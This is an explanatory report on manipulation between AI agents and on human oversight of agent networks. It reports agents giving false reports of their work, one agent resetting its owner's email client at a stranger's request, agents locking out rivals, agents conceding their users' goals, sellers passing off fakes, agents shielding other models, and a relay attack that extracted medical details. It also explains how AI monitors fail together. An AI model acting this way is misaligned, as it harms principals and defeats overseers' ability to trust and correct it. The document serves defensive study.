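Defences fail more often against stronger attackers. According to Ma and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gave attackers the model's weights, plenty of computing power and full knowledge of the defence, and success rates against many published defences rose above 90%. This is a worst case because a rival firm usually can't get a commercial model's weights, although anyone can download an open model's weights.

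Adaptation also changes the calculation of *R*, because it roughly doubled the attack success rate against ProtectAI and raised it 2.7-fold against DataFilter. If the 4.2% success rate from the six-agent test rose as much, it would reach 9% to 11%, and an infected agent would need to reach only about 10 others, instead of 24, for the message to spread. In the recent test of *SPILLWAY*, a trained attacker succeeded in just 0.6% of cases, but that rate might also be higher with adaptation, because the researchers replayed attacks it had already produced and didn't let it adapt to the defence.

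Better models at least make it more expensive to adapt an attack. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that it took 4,002 development runs to find a text that spread well among assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers stopped working on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. At that point the attack was reaching a second assistant about a fifth of the time, and the paper notes that Luna had looked similarly resistant at the same stage.

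### A mediator for trades

Filters and sandboxes don't help when a trading partner breaks its promise. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market in which 18 agents had to barter for goods they couldn't make. An agent could accept a trade and take the other side's goods without delivering its own. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 agents that always cheated.

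In one version of the market, agents could hand a trade to a mediator, a neutral program that carried out the exchange on agreed terms. If both sides used it, neither could cheat. The table compares this with other arrangements, using the total benefit per honest agent:

| Arrangement | Benefit per honest agent |
|---|---|
| Mediator | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut ties with cheats and find new partners | 1,352 |
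| Regulator that fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Paid complaints to a judge | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish each other | 685 |

Four of the seven arrangements did worse than messages alone. Contracts, for example, took several steps to agree, and agents using them completed fewer than a quarter as many trades as agents using only messages. The mediator was free to use and took one step.

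Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with language models and tried six versions of their instructions. The most harmful version reduced the benefit by 13.3%, to 1,350. These attackers cited real trades but invented motives for them, claiming, for example, that a partner was saving its best offers for somebody else. Honest agents could verify the trades but not the motives, so they traded less with each other.

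The researchers conclude that attackers can reduce the benefit of mediation but not eliminate it. The evidence is weak, because they ran each condition only once, with a single model. One version of the attack raised the benefit by 14%, more than the worst attack lowered it. They suggest this happened because those attackers gave honest agents more trading partners, but it could also be random variation. They also didn't report how the market without a mediator did against the smarter attackers.

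A mediator guarantees only that both sides deliver what they agreed to. It could make sure that the furniture dealer's 200 chairs arrive, but not that they are as good as the dealer's agent claimed.

### Warranties that make lying expensive

A warranty can deal with false claims about quality. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o. A good product costs the seller $4 to make and sells for $8. A poor one costs $2, so a seller that passes it off as good earns a profit of $6 instead of $4.

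To offer a warranty, the seller puts down a deposit of $8. A buyer who receives a poor product can pay $1 to challenge the claim and, if the challenge succeeds, receives the deposit. An honest seller always gets the deposit back, so the warranty costs it nothing. A liar loses the deposit whenever a buyer challenges, so if *p* is the chance of a challenge, its average profit is 6 − 8p:

| Chance of a challenge | Honest seller's profit | Liar's average profit |
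|---|---|---|
| 0% | $4 | $6 |
| 25% | $4 | $4 |
| 50% | $4 | $2 |
| 100% | $4 | −$2 |

Lying becomes unprofitable once the chance of a challenge is above 25%. Buyers have a good reason to challenge, because they pay $1 to recover $8. Offering a warranty also signals honesty, because it is cheap only for sellers whose claims are true.

The 25% threshold applies to each sale, but sellers in the simulation could spend only $18 on production per round. This pays for four good products, which earn $16 in profit when sold honestly, or nine poor ones. If the deposits don't count against the budget, selling all nine as good earns 9 × (6 − 8*p*) dollars, where *p* is the share of these fakes that buyers challenge. Lying is then more profitable than honest selling until buyers challenge about 53% of the fakes.

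In five runs of each market, warranties reduced the average number of fakes sold from 45.8 to 14.0, even though total sales rose. Sellers' profits went up by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. Sellers still sold some fakes, partly because they could lie about products without a warranty. Warranties work best if buyers refuse to believe claims made without one.

The comparison probably makes reputation look weaker than it is. Both markets had public ratings, but the buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. The sellers' instructions also allowed them to advertise any quality they liked, so the lies were permitted, although Lei and colleagues describe them as autonomous.

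In further tests, sellers could message each other and were told about financial trouble. Warranties nearly eliminated fakes when the trouble was higher platform fees or debt. They made little difference during a price war, reducing the average number of fakes from 9.8 to 8.0. Even without warranties, sellers in these tests sold far fewer fakes than before, and the study doesn't establish why.

A warranty also works only if someone holds the deposit and the buyer can later check the fact it covers. It could cover a defect in the dealer's chairs, but it would be hard to apply to the claim that another customer is about to buy them.

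### Protective norms among agents

Agents can also learn caution from each other. On Microsoft Research's platform, attacks started a discussion that led one agent to write a privacy manifesto, and other agents used its wording to refuse attacks. New agents reportedly picked up the same norms before anyone had attacked them.

This shows that a protective norm can spread without a person organising it, but not that the manifesto caused the refusals. The agents kept a record of past events, so some may have recognised an attack they had already seen, and Microsoft Research had no similar platform without a manifesto for comparison. The norm could also fade, or an attacker could use the same forum to promote a false one, such as a rule that agents must share their records with "auditors".

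A proper test would run two copies of the platform, hide the manifesto in one, and send both the same new attacks. It should also include harmless requests, because agents that make each other so cautious that they refuse everything would look very secure.

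## What manipulation between agents means for human oversight

Most of these defences let some attacks through, so people still have to notice when someone has manipulated an agent and limit the damage. To do that, they need to:

- see what the agents did;
- find out who caused it;
- step in while it still matters;
- hold a person or a company responsible.

The overseer might be an agent's principal, a company's security team, a platform operator or a regulator. Each can read different records, and evidence of manipulation between agents is often spread across several places.

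### Seeing what happened

An agent's own report is the easiest record to read but the least reliable. Some injections make an agent hide a harmful action from its user, but agents also give false reports without being told to. In a test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher who didn't own the agent Ash gave it a secret, then asked it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with the researcher's approval it reset its owner's entire local email client. It then reported that the secret was gone, although the data was still recoverable. On Microsoft's platform, an agent claimed to have completed a verification process, but the system's logs didn't support the claim.

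Other people and agents may base decisions on an agent's false report, so overseers need a log that the agent doesn't write itself. That log can still name the wrong actor. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the American standards agency, warns that people often give agents their own passwords. The log then attributes the agent's actions to the person. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, linked to whoever operates it. This is harder for consumers' agents, because a shop may not be able to tell an agent from its user.

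Manipulation can also reach the overseer. Microsoft Research found that agents forwarded fabricated security alerts to their own principals. The attacker had never contacted these people, who received the alerts from an agent they presumably trusted.

### Finding who caused it

In another of Microsoft Research's tests, most of the evidence about the cause disappeared after one step. One agent, the target, had information about its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact. The attacker sent a single message to another agent, the relay, and never wrote to the target. The message gave the relay a false errand, which was to help the target settle in and report back.

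The relay wrote to the target in its own words instead of forwarding this message. It said it wanted to be useful and asked what the target's user hoped to do and whether anything was causing difficulty. Over five messages, the target disclosed all four kinds of information and the relay passed them to the attacker, all without the relay's principal knowing.

Each record would contain a different part of the story:

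| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Target agent's log | The relay's polite questions and the target's answers | The attacker, and where the answers went |
| Relay agent's log | The errand, the questions, the answers and the report to the attacker | Any proof that the errand was false |
| Platform's record of all messages | The full route from the attacker to the target and back | Who was behind the attacker's account |

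Microsoft Research concludes that the pattern is visible only at the network level. This is slightly too strong when there is one relay, because the relay's log connects the attacker to the target. But the target's principal, who has the most reason to investigate, usually can't read that log, and the relay's principal has no reason to look at it. If the attacker had used a chain of two relays, no single agent's log would have covered the whole route.

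Investigators using a network-wide record would also have to connect messages that look nothing alike. A search for the attacker's wording might not have found the relay's questions. Timing would help, since the relay wrote to the target soon after hearing from the attacker and then wrote back to the attacker, but many innocent exchanges on a busy platform would follow the same pattern. A provenance record would be more reliable. The software around each agent would log which incoming messages the agent had read before it sent each outgoing one. Even then, if an agent had just read 20 messages, investigators may be left with 20 possible causes.

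Such a record creates a privacy risk. If the platform stores every message, it also stores a second copy of the medical details. If it stored only the sender, recipient, time and links between messages, investigators could trace the route, but they would still need the text of the errand to see that it was false.

### Testing the network as well as the agents

Shapira and colleagues point out that most safety evaluations test one agent at a time. Good results for each agent don't add up to a safe network, partly because an attacker can choose whom to approach. Suppose that every agent refuses a false errand 95% of the time. In a network of 50 agents, an attacker who tries them all will find at least one willing relay with probability:

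1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

This assumes that the agents refuse independently. Copies of one model might nearly all refuse one message and nearly all accept a more persuasive one.

Some failures can't happen when an agent is alone. In Shapira and colleagues' study, an agent read its own earlier messages in a shared channel, mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy.

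Group size can matter too. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a game together and found that larger groups merged a smaller share of their proposed code changes. The drop was steep for two older models. This was a failure of coordination, not manipulation, but it shows that a test with 10 agents can make a network of 80 look better than it is.

Microsoft Research goes further, saying that testing agents in isolation could not have reproduced any of its attacks. This seems overstated for the relay case, since a tester could have sent the target the same friendly questions from an invented colleague and watched it give away the medical details. But that test would not have revealed that another agent would write such questions for a stranger.

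A test of the whole network should measure:

- how many agents a planted message or false claim reaches, and how long it circulates;
- what harm each principal suffers, including principals whose agents the attacker never contacted;
- whether investigators can find the source from the logs they would normally have;
- how long people take to notice the attack and stop it;
- how much ordinary work the agents still complete.

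Researchers would need to repeat the test many times, both with and without an attack. Microsoft Research reports few such measurements in its case studies and calls for controlled benchmarks. The test agents should also resemble the real ones in their memories, contacts and mix of models. Microsoft's agents had weeks of shared history, which a newly created group would lack.

Even a good test result can quickly go out of date, because a network changes whenever someone adds an agent or updates a model. Firms also can't expect rivals to lend their agents for testing. They could use stand-ins built on the same public models, but they wouldn't know what instructions rivals give their agents.

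### Stepping in before it is too late

The self-replicating message on Microsoft's platform circulated for more than twelve minutes and used over 100 model calls. Reviewing those calls at one minute each would have taken a person more than an hour and a half. In the false audit, three messages reached an agent within eight seconds. Someone who reads the logs every hour can investigate attacks like these but can't stop them.

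Delay matters even more while a message is spreading between agents. If the number of infected agents doubles every two minutes, it grows 32-fold in the ten minutes that a person might take to read an alert and respond.

Slower conflicts can also end before anyone looks. Mythos agents on Anthropic's shared server locked out their rivals and later made peace, so a supervisor who checked only the final state would have missed the lockout.

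One way to avoid the delay is to make agents wait for a person's approval before they take risky actions. But in twelve months of testing deployed agents, Microsoft found that its testers exploited failures of human approval more consistently than any other weakness. NIST compares part of the problem to login systems that send too many prompts. If an agent constantly asks for permission, people get used to clicking "allow" without reading, which is known as consent fatigue.

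Microsoft recommends that fixed rules decide when an agent must ask for approval, and that the request describe the actual tool calls rather than repeat the agent's account of them. It also recommends breaking combined actions into parts and requiring stricter approval for actions that are hard to undo.

Breaking actions into parts could make consent fatigue worse, though, unless harmless parts go through without approval. NIST mentions the opposite approach, in which a person approves an agent's plan in advance. This means fewer interruptions, but the person can't yet see what other agents will say to theirs. An approved plan to negotiate with the furniture dealer, for example, would still need a firm price limit.

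It makes sense for automatic limits to act first and for people to decide what happens next. A program can pause an agent within seconds of a suspicious burst of messages, giving a person time to investigate. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a guide from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, includes checking and strengthening containment before agents resume work. However, every false alarm stops useful work until somebody reviews the alarm.

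### AI overseers with the same blind spots

A monitoring model can read logs much faster than a person. But it has to read the other agents' text, so false claims and injected instructions can mislead it too. Its mistakes may also be more harmful than an ordinary agent's, because people will probably look less closely when it reports no problems. The three agencies' guide treats checking and securing the monitors as a separate practice.

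A company could add more overseers, but this helps much less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose that three overseers each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same attack with probability:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Now suppose that in half of all cases they act as one, so that either all three catch the attack or all three miss it. In the other half, they err independently. Each still misses 10% overall, but the share that all three miss is:

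0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 5.05%

That is about 50 times as many missed attacks. Adding more overseers of the same kind hardly helps:

| Share of cases in which they act as one | Attacks missed by all of three overseers | Attacks missed by all of ten overseers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | Almost none |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.05% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

The shares in the first column are invented, but similar overseers could well fail together because copies of one model tend to make the same choices.

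Overseers can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence. Shapira and colleagues describe a researcher who emailed Doug and Mira, two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The researcher claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the message, but to check it they relied on a reply from the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen. They then treated their agreement as extra confirmation, even though an impostor controlling that account could have deceived both agents with the same reply.

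Using different models as overseers might therefore not be enough if they all read the same messages and rely on the same account of events. Giving them different evidence would probably help more. For instance, one could read the agents' messages while another compares payments with the company's order records. A simple program that enforces a price limit can't be persuaded, though it catches only the problems its rule covers.

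Anthropic has some indirect evidence that the set-up matters even when the model stays the same. It used Claude Mythos Preview to search for software flaws in two ways. Agents working separately on assigned code found 21 flaws, while a group of 45 that could coordinate found 266 but missed 9 of the 21. The comparison isn't clean, because the group used about four times as much text and could search more widely. Finding flaws in code is also different from spotting manipulation.

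A company can measure how independent its overseers are by planting known attacks and counting how many every overseer misses. With three overseers that each miss 10% of attacks, all three would miss an average of 0.1 out of 100 planted attacks if their errors were independent, compared with about 5 in the example above. Testing each overseer separately would show a 10% miss rate in both cases.

An AI overseer might miss an attack by accident, but it might also fail to report a problem it has noticed. Agents have sometimes protected other models even when doing so violated their instructions.

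### Deciding who is responsible

Even a complete record doesn't settle who is responsible for the harm. Shapira and colleagues discuss a case in which Ash reset its owner's email client. They ask whether the fault lay with the researcher who requested the reset, the agent, the owner who hadn't limited its access, the developers of OpenClaw, or the company that trained the model. They leave the question open and note that psychology, philosophy and law approach it differently.

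The researchers report that they gave the agents wider powers than the default settings allow and did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which advise against letting untrusted people message an agent directly. This weakens the case against OpenClaw's developers and puts more of the responsibility on whoever set up the agent. It doesn't clear the model's developer, because the model still carried out a stranger's destructive request.

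The relay case is harder because, although the attacker is clearly to blame, the target's principal may never learn that there was one. Only the relay appears in the target's log, so the relay's principal could seem responsible for a theft they knew nothing about. That person is also a victim, since a stranger used their agent without permission. Still, it seems reasonable to expect owners to limit which tasks their agents will do for strangers. An owner who set no limits might bear some responsibility for carelessness, but not the same responsibility as someone who planned the theft, and nobody can tell the two apart without a record of the full route.

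Agents can also fail their principals by settling a dispute too readily. In the self-serving contest over the shared server, two agents gave up what their users had asked for, although no outsider had deceived them or broken into the system. Within one company, a manager could review and reverse the settlement. If the agents belonged to different firms, the winner might already have acted on the deal, and the firms would have to argue over whether the losing agents had authority to concede.

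Firms could avoid some of these disputes by stating in advance what their agents may give up. A purchasing agent might be free to accept a later delivery date, for example, but need approval to change the number of chairs. When no rule applies, the agent should stop and ask, as some agents in the server experiment eventually did. Agents are useful largely because they can work without supervision, so every extra stop takes away some of that benefit, a tension Anthropic acknowledges.

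Shapira and colleagues propose, as a minimum standard, that companies that build or deploy agents state what human oversight exists, what it can realistically achieve and which failures remain possible. Such a statement would make it harder for a company to claim afterwards that a person had been in control, though it would not decide who pays for any harm. Courts face a related problem in antitrust cases, where agents may fix prices without any person agreeing to it.

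### Public rules in late 2026

US work on agent identity is still at an early stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outlined a possible NIST project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project would apply existing identity standards to agents, link their actions to the people who authorised them, and track where their data came from. Booth, Fisher and colleagues also ask how to make logs tamper-proof and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection.

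The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, warned in March that people and agents already expect more from identity systems than companies have built. NIST's draft received over 600 formal responses, according to the description of Identiverse's conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which calls the project "planned". NIST has also begun a blog series, and the second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), came out in October.

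The draft focuses on agents inside a company, where the company can see and control more. It explicitly leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, although NIST might cover public-facing agents later. The first version of the project would therefore help a firm manage its own purchasing agent but not the dealer's agent it negotiates with.

Better identity systems would also solve only part of the problem. They would help investigators find out who sent a message, but they wouldn't show whether its purpose was legitimate. In the relay case, the target could still have answered the relay's questions even if every account had had a correct name and valid credentials.

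The guide from NIST, NSA and CISA covers incident response more broadly. Its ten practices include keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity, coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. All ten are voluntary. The guide is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them.

Its definition of a "control incident" fits manipulation poorly. The term covers significant actions that break an operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed. The sabotage on Anthropic's server would probably count, because nobody ordered it. The relay's behaviour apparently wouldn't, because an attacker directed it. The target's disclosure is harder to classify, because the agent that instructed the target was itself a victim. A company might still handle both as ordinary security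 incidents, but counts of control incidents could leave out much of the manipulation between agents.

The European Union has binding powers, but they apply to the companies that provide general-purpose models. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

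The Commission could use these powers to ask how well a model resists manipulation by other agents. But a provider may not be able to see the networks that its customers' agents join, and two safe models can still form an unsafe network. The rules for general-purpose models also don't cover whether the relay's owner, the target's owner or the platform should compensate the person whose medical details leaked. Other law, such as contract or data protection law, may help settle this if someone can prove what happened.

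Neither NIST's identity project nor the EU's powers over general-purpose models creates a shared record of what different firms' agents do to each other. A platform operator can keep such a record for its own users, but when two firms' agents deal with each other by email, each firm may have only its half of the evidence.
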